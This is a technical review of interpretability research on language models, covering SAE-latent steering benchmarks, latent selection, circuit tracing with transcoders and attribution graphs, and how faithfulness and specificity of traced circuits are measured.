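Good detectors were often poor at steering. The probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. Using labelled examples to choose latents greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. ReFT-r1 used a single direction and steered much better than these latents, so the method of adding a direction was not the main obstacle.

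Bad labels probably explain part of the SAEs' low score. If a latent has the wrong label, steering with it can work and still score 0, because the judge checks the output for the concept named in the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels they used tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract properties.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad and colleagues replied that researchers should select latents by what they do to the output. To compute their output score, they first pass the latent's direction through the model's final step, which turns it into a score for every token, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. They then amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and check how far the best-placed of the 20 tokens has risen in rank and probability. In effect, this is a brief steering test that needs no labelled data.

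In samples of 100 latents per layer, those whose activating words matched the words they promoted were concentrated in early layers, and high output scores in late ones. Few latents scored highly on both. The group then reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B with 1,000 pairs of concepts and latents:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
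| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of the gain appeared before any selection. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. Selection raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and by 21 per cent at layer 31 compared with their unselected run. The average after selection also omits concepts whose latents failed the test, so the improvement does not apply to them, while the averages for LoRA and prompting cover every concept.

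In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tried steering with better labels. They matched latents in two layers of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. Steering came close to AxBench's original LoRA score on several forums but stayed below prompting. Selecting latents without the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels account for much of the performance.

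The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. But the judge missed some of the method's successes. For example, a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. The method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

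*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more top-ranked latents did not consistently improve steering under any selection method it tested, because some of those latents had little effect or a harmful one.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The SAEs had about 16,000 latents each and covered five designs and six L0 levels, from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, the group compared the automated interpretability score with the average AxBench score of 100 labelled latents.

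Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.159 to 0.419. The correlation would be 1 if the more interpretable SAE steered better in every pair, and −1 if it never did. Ignoring ties, 0.298 means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and close to zero or slightly negative among the densest, although each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs.

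Wang and colleagues then selected the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Selecting latents by the output score that Arad and colleagues used raised the averages less, to 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 respectively. But Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so some of the gain may be due to chance. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to 0.082, not significantly different from zero.

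Because the study compares whole dictionaries, it does not show whether a well-labelled latent steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. Automated measures of SAEs can also be very noisy, and noise in either score would weaken the correlation. Still, researchers cannot rely on an interpretability score to choose an SAE for steering.

### Repeating the demonstrations on an open model

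Much of the early enthusiasm for steering came from Anthropic's demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. In one, researchers clamped a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum value and asked the model how to get to a nearby shop. Its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge and colleagues tried similar demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers.

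The basic steering effect reappeared. Amplifying a coffee latent in layer 18 changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a description of a Swedish breakfast. The same latent was active on German and Japanese text about coffee. Steering with latents for sadness and list-making also changed the output in line with their labels.

Amplifying other latents failed in different ways. Amplifying a tennis latent at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. A latent for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5, but at strengths 6 and 8 it produced hot tea first and coffee only afterwards. When the researchers amplified a "pigeon" latent and asked the model for an example of a bird, it answered with the American robin at every strength they tried.

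Another latent, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". The input-side and output-side evidence agree, and only the label is wrong.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say the examples are not representative, so the failures can't be used to estimate how often steering fails. Each example also appears to be a single sampled continuation. A small push in almost any direction might have changed baseball to soccer, and repeated samples would show whether the tennis latent contributed to the change. The examples are better evidence against relying on a latent's label without testing the latent.

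Removing a latent with several meanings can do unwanted damage. One latent, supposedly for exposure to hazards, was also active on photographic exposure, and suppressing it affected both uses. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested a gentler intervention that reduces a unit's value without setting it to zero. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1 with five data sets, this partial suppression gave more precise control over concepts when applied to SAE latents than when applied to the models' own neurons.

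Their preferred version sets how much to suppress a latent based on the range of values it typically takes when the concept is present. Among the methods they compared, it removed concepts effectively with the smallest loss in the model's ability to predict text. This supports using SAEs as editing tools, but it also suggests that many latents still mix concepts, since a latent with only one meaning would need less careful suppression.

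### Latents that match a feature but never activate

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) audited SAE latents that seemed to match a feature because their directions were similar. Bal used a toy model that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on this model, paired each of the 22 features with the latent closest to it in direction, and presented each feature alone 500 times. Bal called a match causally inert if the paired latent was never active in these trials.

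In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were inert. The paper's abstract describes this as 77 per cent of the features that passed a similarity threshold of 0.90, but only one of the 17 passed it. A rerun with stricter control of the computation found far fewer inert features. They made up 3 of the 18 features that passed the threshold in the poor SAE, and 2 of the 22 in a good SAE, where all the features passed.

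All five inert matches in the rerun had the same cause. As in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the model had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. The SAE learned one latent for each pair, and because latents cannot be negative, each latent was active for only one of the two features. Bal's matching rule ignored the sign of the similarity, so it matched each latent to both features. A rule that took the sign into account would have excluded these matches.

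The pairs still show that steering along a latent's direction can change a feature that the latent does not detect. Pushing the direction backwards raised the opposite feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the average other feature, even though ablating the latent had no effect on the opposite feature. A safety monitor based on this latent would miss the opposite feature every time, but a steering test would suggest that the latent controlled it.

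Bal also audited one layer of GPT-2 Small using 83 concepts, from astronomy to beekeeping, with eight prompts that contained each concept and eight that did not. Bal used the difference in average activations between the two sets of prompts to approximate each unknown feature direction, and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert. With so few matches, the true rate of inert matches could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. Ablating a matched latent typically changed the words for its own concept only about 1.6 times as much as those for the other concepts, compared with about 134 times in the good toy SAE.

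### Many directions can steer

Reliable steering does not show that a latent is one of the model's natural units. Suppose later layers read a feature along a direction *u*, and we add *c* times another direction *v*, where both directions have length 1. This changes their reading by *c*(*v* · *u*). If the cosine similarity between *v* and *u* is only 0.6, a push along *v* has the same effect on the reading as a push along *u* when it is 1.67 times as long. The part of the push perpendicular to *u* may do harm or make no difference. Tuning the strength separately for each latent, as these studies do, hides much of the difference between the right direction and a nearby one. This may help explain why the partly frozen dictionaries tested by Korznikov and colleagues could edit facts about as well as trained ones. The two rival dictionaries for dog breeds would also both pass a steering test,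 because pushing along either the general dog direction or the greyhound direction makes "barked" more likely.

Strong steering creates another problem because it can take the model outside its normal range. Suppose a later neuron needs an input of 4 to become active, and a latent adds at most 2 on ordinary text. If nothing else contributes, the latent never activates that neuron. Clamped to five times its maximum, the latent adds 10 and activates the neuron, which may change the model's answer through a connection the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues found that, with every method they tested, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

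A more informative experiment would keep the latent within the range of values it takes on ordinary text and compare the effect of changing it with the effect of equally large changes along nearby directions. If the effect were strongest along the latent's own direction and weakened as the angle from it grew, that would be evidence that later layers respond to that direction in particular. It would not rule out a different dictionary in which the same direction is the sum of two others.

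## How do researchers trace a circuit?

Researchers trace circuits to find which earlier parts of a model activate a latent and which later parts carry its effect to the output. Steering shows what the latent can do to the output, but it does not identify these parts.

### The model as a graph

Researchers treat the model as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes are parts of the model, and an edge joins two parts if the output of one forms part of the input to the other. Because all layers share the residual stream, nearly every part has an edge to every part in later layers. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) define a circuit as a minimal subgraph that carries out a specific task. Tracing a circuit means finding the few nodes and edges that matter for a behaviour.

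Researchers first have to choose the circuit's nodes. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, few enough to test one at a time, but a single head or block can do many unrelated jobs. The model also has 36,864 neurons, which need no learned dictionary but are often polysemantic. SAE latents are easier to label, but they miss whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Token position matters too, because a head can be essential at one token and irrelevant at the next. Haklay and colleagues point out that earlier search methods did not distinguish between positions.

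### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. In the indirect-object task, the clean prompt can be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a sentence from Makelov and colleagues' SAE tests. The answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave", so the answer becomes "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up.

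Researchers measure the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose this difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. They run the corrupted prompt again, but copy in one head's output from the clean run. If the difference rises to 0, copying that output has restored half of the difference between the two runs. To test an edge, which is a connection between two heads, they change only what the first head passes to the second.

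Kevin Wang and colleagues used such tests in 2022 to trace the task in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the last token, where it steers a final group of heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" into the prediction.

Each patch needs another run of the model. That is affordable for 144 heads, but not for millions of latents at every token.

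### Estimating effects from gradients

A faster method estimates the effect of every patch at once. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*a* measures how quickly the result *L* changes when an activation *a* changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every node. Multiplying it by the difference between the two runs gives the attribution score:

score = (*a*_clean − *a*_corrupted) × ∂*L*/∂*a*

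This estimate is exact only if *L* changes at a constant rate. Suppose that *L* = 3 × ReLU(*a* − 1), and that *a* is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The patch raises *L* from 0 to 3, so its true effect is 3. At the corrupted value the gradient is 0, so the score is 2 × 0 = 0, which misses the effect entirely. At the clean value the gradient is 3, so the score is 2 × 3 = 6, twice the true effect.

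EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradient is 0 for half the way and 3 for the other half. The average of 1.5 gives the correct score of 2 × 1.5 = 3. In practice, EAP-IG moves the input embeddings in steps from one prompt to the other. The activations inside the model may not move in a straight line, so the estimate is usually not exact. EAP-IG also needs a backward pass for every step.

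RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass because it changes the rules for computing the gradient. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant. For example, SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU used in many recent models, turns an input of 1 into about 0.73. Its slope there is 0.93, so the ordinary gradient would credit the input with 0.93. RelP instead uses the ratio of output to input, 0.73, which is exactly what the input contributed compared with an input of 0.

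RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If the quantities are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but the ordinary method credits each with 12, for a total of 24. Halving the gradient credits each with 6, for the correct total of 12. Arora and colleagues then multiply the gradient by the activation instead of by the difference in activation between two runs, so they don't need a corrupted prompt.

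In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) compared several ways to select latents for the indirect-object task in Llama 3.2 1B. They kept 200 active latents per prompt and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, with 0 meaning no change. Selecting by attribution score gave 0.85, and an adapted version of RelP gave 0.87. Selecting the most active latents gave 1.32, so strong activity is a poor guide to importance.

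Patching latents individually gave 1.22, worse than either approximation. Redundancy may be one reason, since removing one of two latents that have the same effect changes little. Two latents can also matter only together. Chen and colleagues measure this by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect. Using the result to choose latents near the cut-off improved the figure from 1.33 to 1.22 when they kept 50 latents, but made no difference at 200. The improvement at 50 is modest because results varied widely between prompts.

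### From sparse feature circuits to transcoders

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues combined these estimates with SAEs to build sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are SAE latents and the SAEs' error terms. They used attribution scores to select the nodes and edges that most affect a behaviour. The latents' labels make the circuit easier to read than a list of attention heads.

SAEs have a drawback for tracing circuits, because they describe activations and not the computation between them. A latent before an MLP block affects a latent after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the size of the effect depends on what else is active.

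A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP block itself. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but it is trained to approximate the block's output from the block's input. Researchers can replace the block with a trained transcoder and see which latents it uses to compute the output.

A cross-layer transcoder goes further by letting a latent write to its own layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, reconstruct the output of the MLP block in layer ℓ as a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

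*m̂*_ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) *z*₁ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) *z*₂ + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) *z*_ℓ

Here *m̂*_ℓ is the reconstruction, *z*₁ lists the values of the latents in layer 1, and W_dec^(1→ℓ) holds the directions those latents write to layer ℓ. The training loss is the sum of the errors of all layers plus a penalty for active latents.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs, because models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide part of what the model does. In the graph from the separate transcoders, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent and the two groups then reinforced each other, but the cross-layer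 graph showed neither step.

Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and that one with 5 million latents for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which latents influenced one another, and the output, on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues start by replacing all the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. The resulting replacement model makes mistakes of its own. With a transcoder of 10 million latents, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

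The researchers next adapt the replacement model to a single prompt. They record the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each earlier token) and keep them fixed. They do the same for normalisation, in which each layer divides the numbers it reads by their overall size. Both normally depend on everything in the residual stream, so freezing them removes most of the remaining nonlinearity. The researchers then add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at each layer and token. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

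Effects between latents are now linear. The edge from a source latent *s* to a target latent *t* is

*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source and *w* adds up every route from the source to the target, either directly through the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its value before the activation threshold. Suppose a latent that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas latent, 1 from a latent that promotes capitals and 0.5 from an error node, for a total of 4.5. If its threshold is 2, it is active. Without the Texas latent the total would be 1.5, and it would switch off.

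Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers turn the edges into each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring their signs. In the example, the Texas latent's share is 3/4.5, or 67 per cent. The influence of a node on the output is the sum over all paths between them of the shares multiplied together along each path. If **A** is the matrix of shares, the matrix of total influence is

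**B** = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ − **I**

If researchers keep the nodes that supply about 80 per cent of the influence, they typically retain a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. That can still be hundreds of nodes, so they combine latents with similar roles into groups called supernodes. Which latents count as similar depends on the prompt. For example, when the model had to write an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues grouped three latents that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the initial D mattered.

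The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or amplify a supernode in the original model and check whether other latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Part of this agreement is automatic because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next comes from the same weights that produced the edge. Researchers learn more from whether the change continues through later steps to the output.

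The way researchers choose interventions also makes a hypothesis somewhat more likely to pass its test. Setting latents to zero often has too little effect, so Ameisen and colleagues usually push them to negative values. They also try intervening at several layers and typically use the one with the largest effect. A successful test is therefore much better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

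### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might identify the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

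In the graph, Dallas latents activated Texas latents, and the word "capital" activated latents that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital latents together activated latents that promote "Austin". Some edges also ran directly from Dallas latents to Austin latents.

Lindsey and colleagues settled on their labels and groups of latents before testing them. Suppressing the Dallas group reduced the activity of the Texas group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group reduced the activity of the group that promotes capitals but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When the group that promotes capitals was itself suppressed, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

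The researchers then replaced Texas with California in the model's internal representation. To find the latents that represented California, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some required a stronger intervention.

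The swap is good evidence that later layers can take a state from these latents and look up its capital, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce "Sacramento". It does not measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the memorised link, because a strong enough intervention could override that link even if it normally contributes a lot.

Researchers have since found the same intermediate step in other models. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 similar questions for Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Latents for the intermediate place appeared in 99 of the pruned graphs. Suppressing these latents made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely, including on questions that the model had got wrong.

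*MicroLens* (2026) repeated the swap in Gemma 3 4B without using transcoder latents. Its method reads words from the residual stream, and it detected "Texas" at the token "Dallas" from about layer 7. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at that token again produced "Sacramento". Because two such different methods agree, the Texas step is unlikely to be an artifact of transcoders. However, a second swap with different timing made the model name a state instead of its capital.

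### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas prompt is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own rough judgement, but it is useful because their examples were chosen for having worked and could suggest a higher success rate. Even in the successful cases, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does.

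Error nodes are one reason a trace can fail. They affect other nodes but have no inputs, so researchers cannot follow a path back past one. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much error nodes matter. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt.

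The replacement score is stricter than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. If a path has three steps and errors supply 20 per cent of the input at each, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 when each layer had a separate transcoder.

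Errors are worst on unusual text, which can be the text safety researchers most want to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal.

The graphs also normally show only active latents, although an inactive one can be important. Haiku has latents that make it more likely to say it cannot answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain an answer about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these latents are off and why. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", but researchers have no general way to pick out the relevant latents from millions of inactive ones.

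Each graph is also limited to one prompt. A review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others compares the graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Researchers using attribution graphs to study addition found latents that work like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. Other researchers found that models add by rotating numbers along a helix. The review suggests that transcoders can break up a shape like this, as SAEs can break up the circle of weekdays.

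### Tracing attention

Freezing the attention patterns hides why a head attended to one token instead of another, which on some prompts is what researchers most need to explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the original graph showed only that information had moved from the earlier "Sally" to the end of the prompt. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct.

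In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score that a token *q* gives to an earlier token *k* is

score = *x*_qᵀ *W* *x*_k

where *x*_q and *x*_k are the residual streams at the two tokens and *W* is a matrix specific to the head. If SAEs split each stream into a sum of latents' contributions, the score splits into one term for every pair of latents, plus terms for offsets and errors. Researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most.

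They also need to know which heads carried each edge. The number of chains of heads that can carry information between two transcoder latents grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge covers one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. But this makes effects through the MLP blocks nonlinear again, a problem that transcoders had solved.

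For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method identified heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by attending to the word before it. When the researchers removed that mark from the input to the later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

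Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question matched the fruit, and another set did so when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" latents with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check simple sums. The researchers had guessed that the model would recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

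The method explains individual attention scores better than it explains which tokens a head ends up attending to, because a token's share of the attention depends on how its score compares with the others. Errors also still limit what the method can explain. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to latents that mark a correct answer, but error nodes hid most of how the model had computed those latents.

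### Open tools and automatic labels

Outside researchers could not repeat the work on Claude, whose weights are private. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library, circuit-tracer, that builds attribution graphs for open models. Users can also create and explore graphs on Neuronpedia without running anything. The library first supported small Gemma and Llama models and later added Qwen3 4B. According to the review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site, and independent versions of the method had reproduced many of the original findings. The mechanisms in these small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

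Training a new cross-layer transcoder has also become easier. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduced a library for the whole process and used it to train a transcoder with about a million latents for Llama 3.2 1B. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and compression cut the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. The transcoders for this model and GPT-2 reached replacement scores of about 0.8, though the library still freezes attention.

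Reading the graphs is still slow, and a researcher can take one to two hours to annotate one fully. Several teams have tried to automate this. Patel and colleagues gave the latents' labels to a language model, GPT-5 mini, and asked it to group the latents. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 latents. On the Dallas-style questions, the model found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 cases.

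They also compared the method's automatic groups with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. A second language model received a description of a group and ten passages, and had to pick the five that activated latents in the group. It was right 82 per cent of the time for both automatic and human-made groups, and 55 per cent for random ones. The test shows that the automatic groups have coherent descriptions, but not that the latents in a group do the same job. The method ignores the graph's edges, and its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known structure.

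Other methods use more evidence than the labels. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variations on the original prompt, with the same structure but different names or places, and groups latents by how they respond. Arora and colleagues instead calculate which words of the prompt activated each unit and which possible answers it promoted, then group units that are similar in both respects. This separates units that react to the same words but push towards opposite answers. Their system, which they ran on neurons, also writes a description of each group and tests whether another model can predict the group's behaviour from it. On the capitals task, its descriptions of what activated the groups scored about as well as human ones (0.77 against 0.78 for the human ones), and its descriptions of their effects on the answer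 scored better (0.81 against 0.65).

When graphs take little effort to annotate, researchers can look for mechanisms that nobody has guessed in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most promising and found two interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Latents for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "of the Flathead River". This suggests that it had planned to name a river, but the researchers did not suppress the river latents to check.

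## Does a traced circuit show how the model does a task?

Swapping Texas for California tests one step of a circuit. Researchers also want to know whether the whole circuit accounts for the behaviour, and whether another method or set of examples would have produced a different circuit. Even a circuit that reproduces the model's answers can be wrong about how the model computes them.

### Faithfulness and completeness

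Faithfulness measures how much of a behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common formula:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is a score for the behaviour, *G* is the full model, *C* is the circuit alone and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. In the indirect-object task, *m* can be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose *m* is 3 for the full model, −3 when activations from the corrupted prompt replace all the model's own, and 2.4 when only the circuit is intact. Faithfulness is then (2.4 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.9. It can exceed 1 if the ablated parts were lowering *m*.

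A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that do the same job as the ones it contains. To test for this, Kevin Wang and colleagues removed a set of parts *K* from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results:

incompleteness = |*m*(*C* without *K*) − *m*(*G* without *K*)|

A complete circuit gives a small value for every choice of *K*. Suppose two heads can each produce the full score of 3 alone, and the circuit contains only the first. Its faithfulness is 1. But removing the first head lowers the circuit's score to −3, while the model's score stays at 3 because the second head takes over. The incompleteness is 6, as large as the whole effect. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so some studies remove only the entire circuit and check that the model then fails. (The completeness score for attribution graphs is a different measure, which concerns error nodes.)

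### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Both scores depend on what researchers substitute for the outputs of the parts they ablate. Zero ablation sets a part's output to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the part's output on another prompt.

Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes ReLU(*s* + *b* − 4), where *s* comes from inside the circuit and *b* from outside it. On the prompt under study, *s* is 1 and *b* is 6, so the output is 3. Across similar prompts, *b* is 6 half the time and 2 the other half. Zero ablation sets *b* to 0, which gives an output of 0, and the circuit seems to fail. Mean ablation sets *b* to 4, a value it never takes, and gives 1. Resample ablation gives 3 or 0, depending on which prompt supplies *b*.

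Zero ablation can therefore break a circuit by removing information that is the same on every prompt. The other two methods have the opposite problem, because they leave it in place. If the replacement activations come from sentences with the same template, the circuit has to account only for what differs between the sentences. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that circuits found this way typically fail when researchers set everything outside them to zero.

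Scores also depend on whether a circuit consists of parts or of the connections between them, called edges. In many studies, researchers search for individual edges but then score the circuit with every outgoing edge of any part that has at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

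### Consistency and specificity

Even a faithful circuit reveals little about how a model does a task if the circuit changes from one example to the next, or if every other task needs the same parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for both problems in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

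For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10 per cent of units with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual neurons. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 24 units and the task's circuit includes 21 of them, that example's share is 88 per cent.

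Necessity is measured as the accuracy a task loses when its circuit is ablated, minus the loss when an equal number of random units of the same types are ablated. This difference is expressed as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus its average loss when another task's circuit is ablated.

| Units and attribution method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
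|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent and important, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred across examples. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

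The lack of specificity comes partly from how EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, 26 of them MLP blocks, so the top 10 per cent is about 24 units. EAP-IG ranked MLP blocks so highly that they filled nearly all of these places, which made the circuits for any two tasks almost identical. Removing nearly every MLP block would ruin most tasks. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because heads made up more than half of most circuits in the Llama and Qwen models, where the average gap was still under 3 points.

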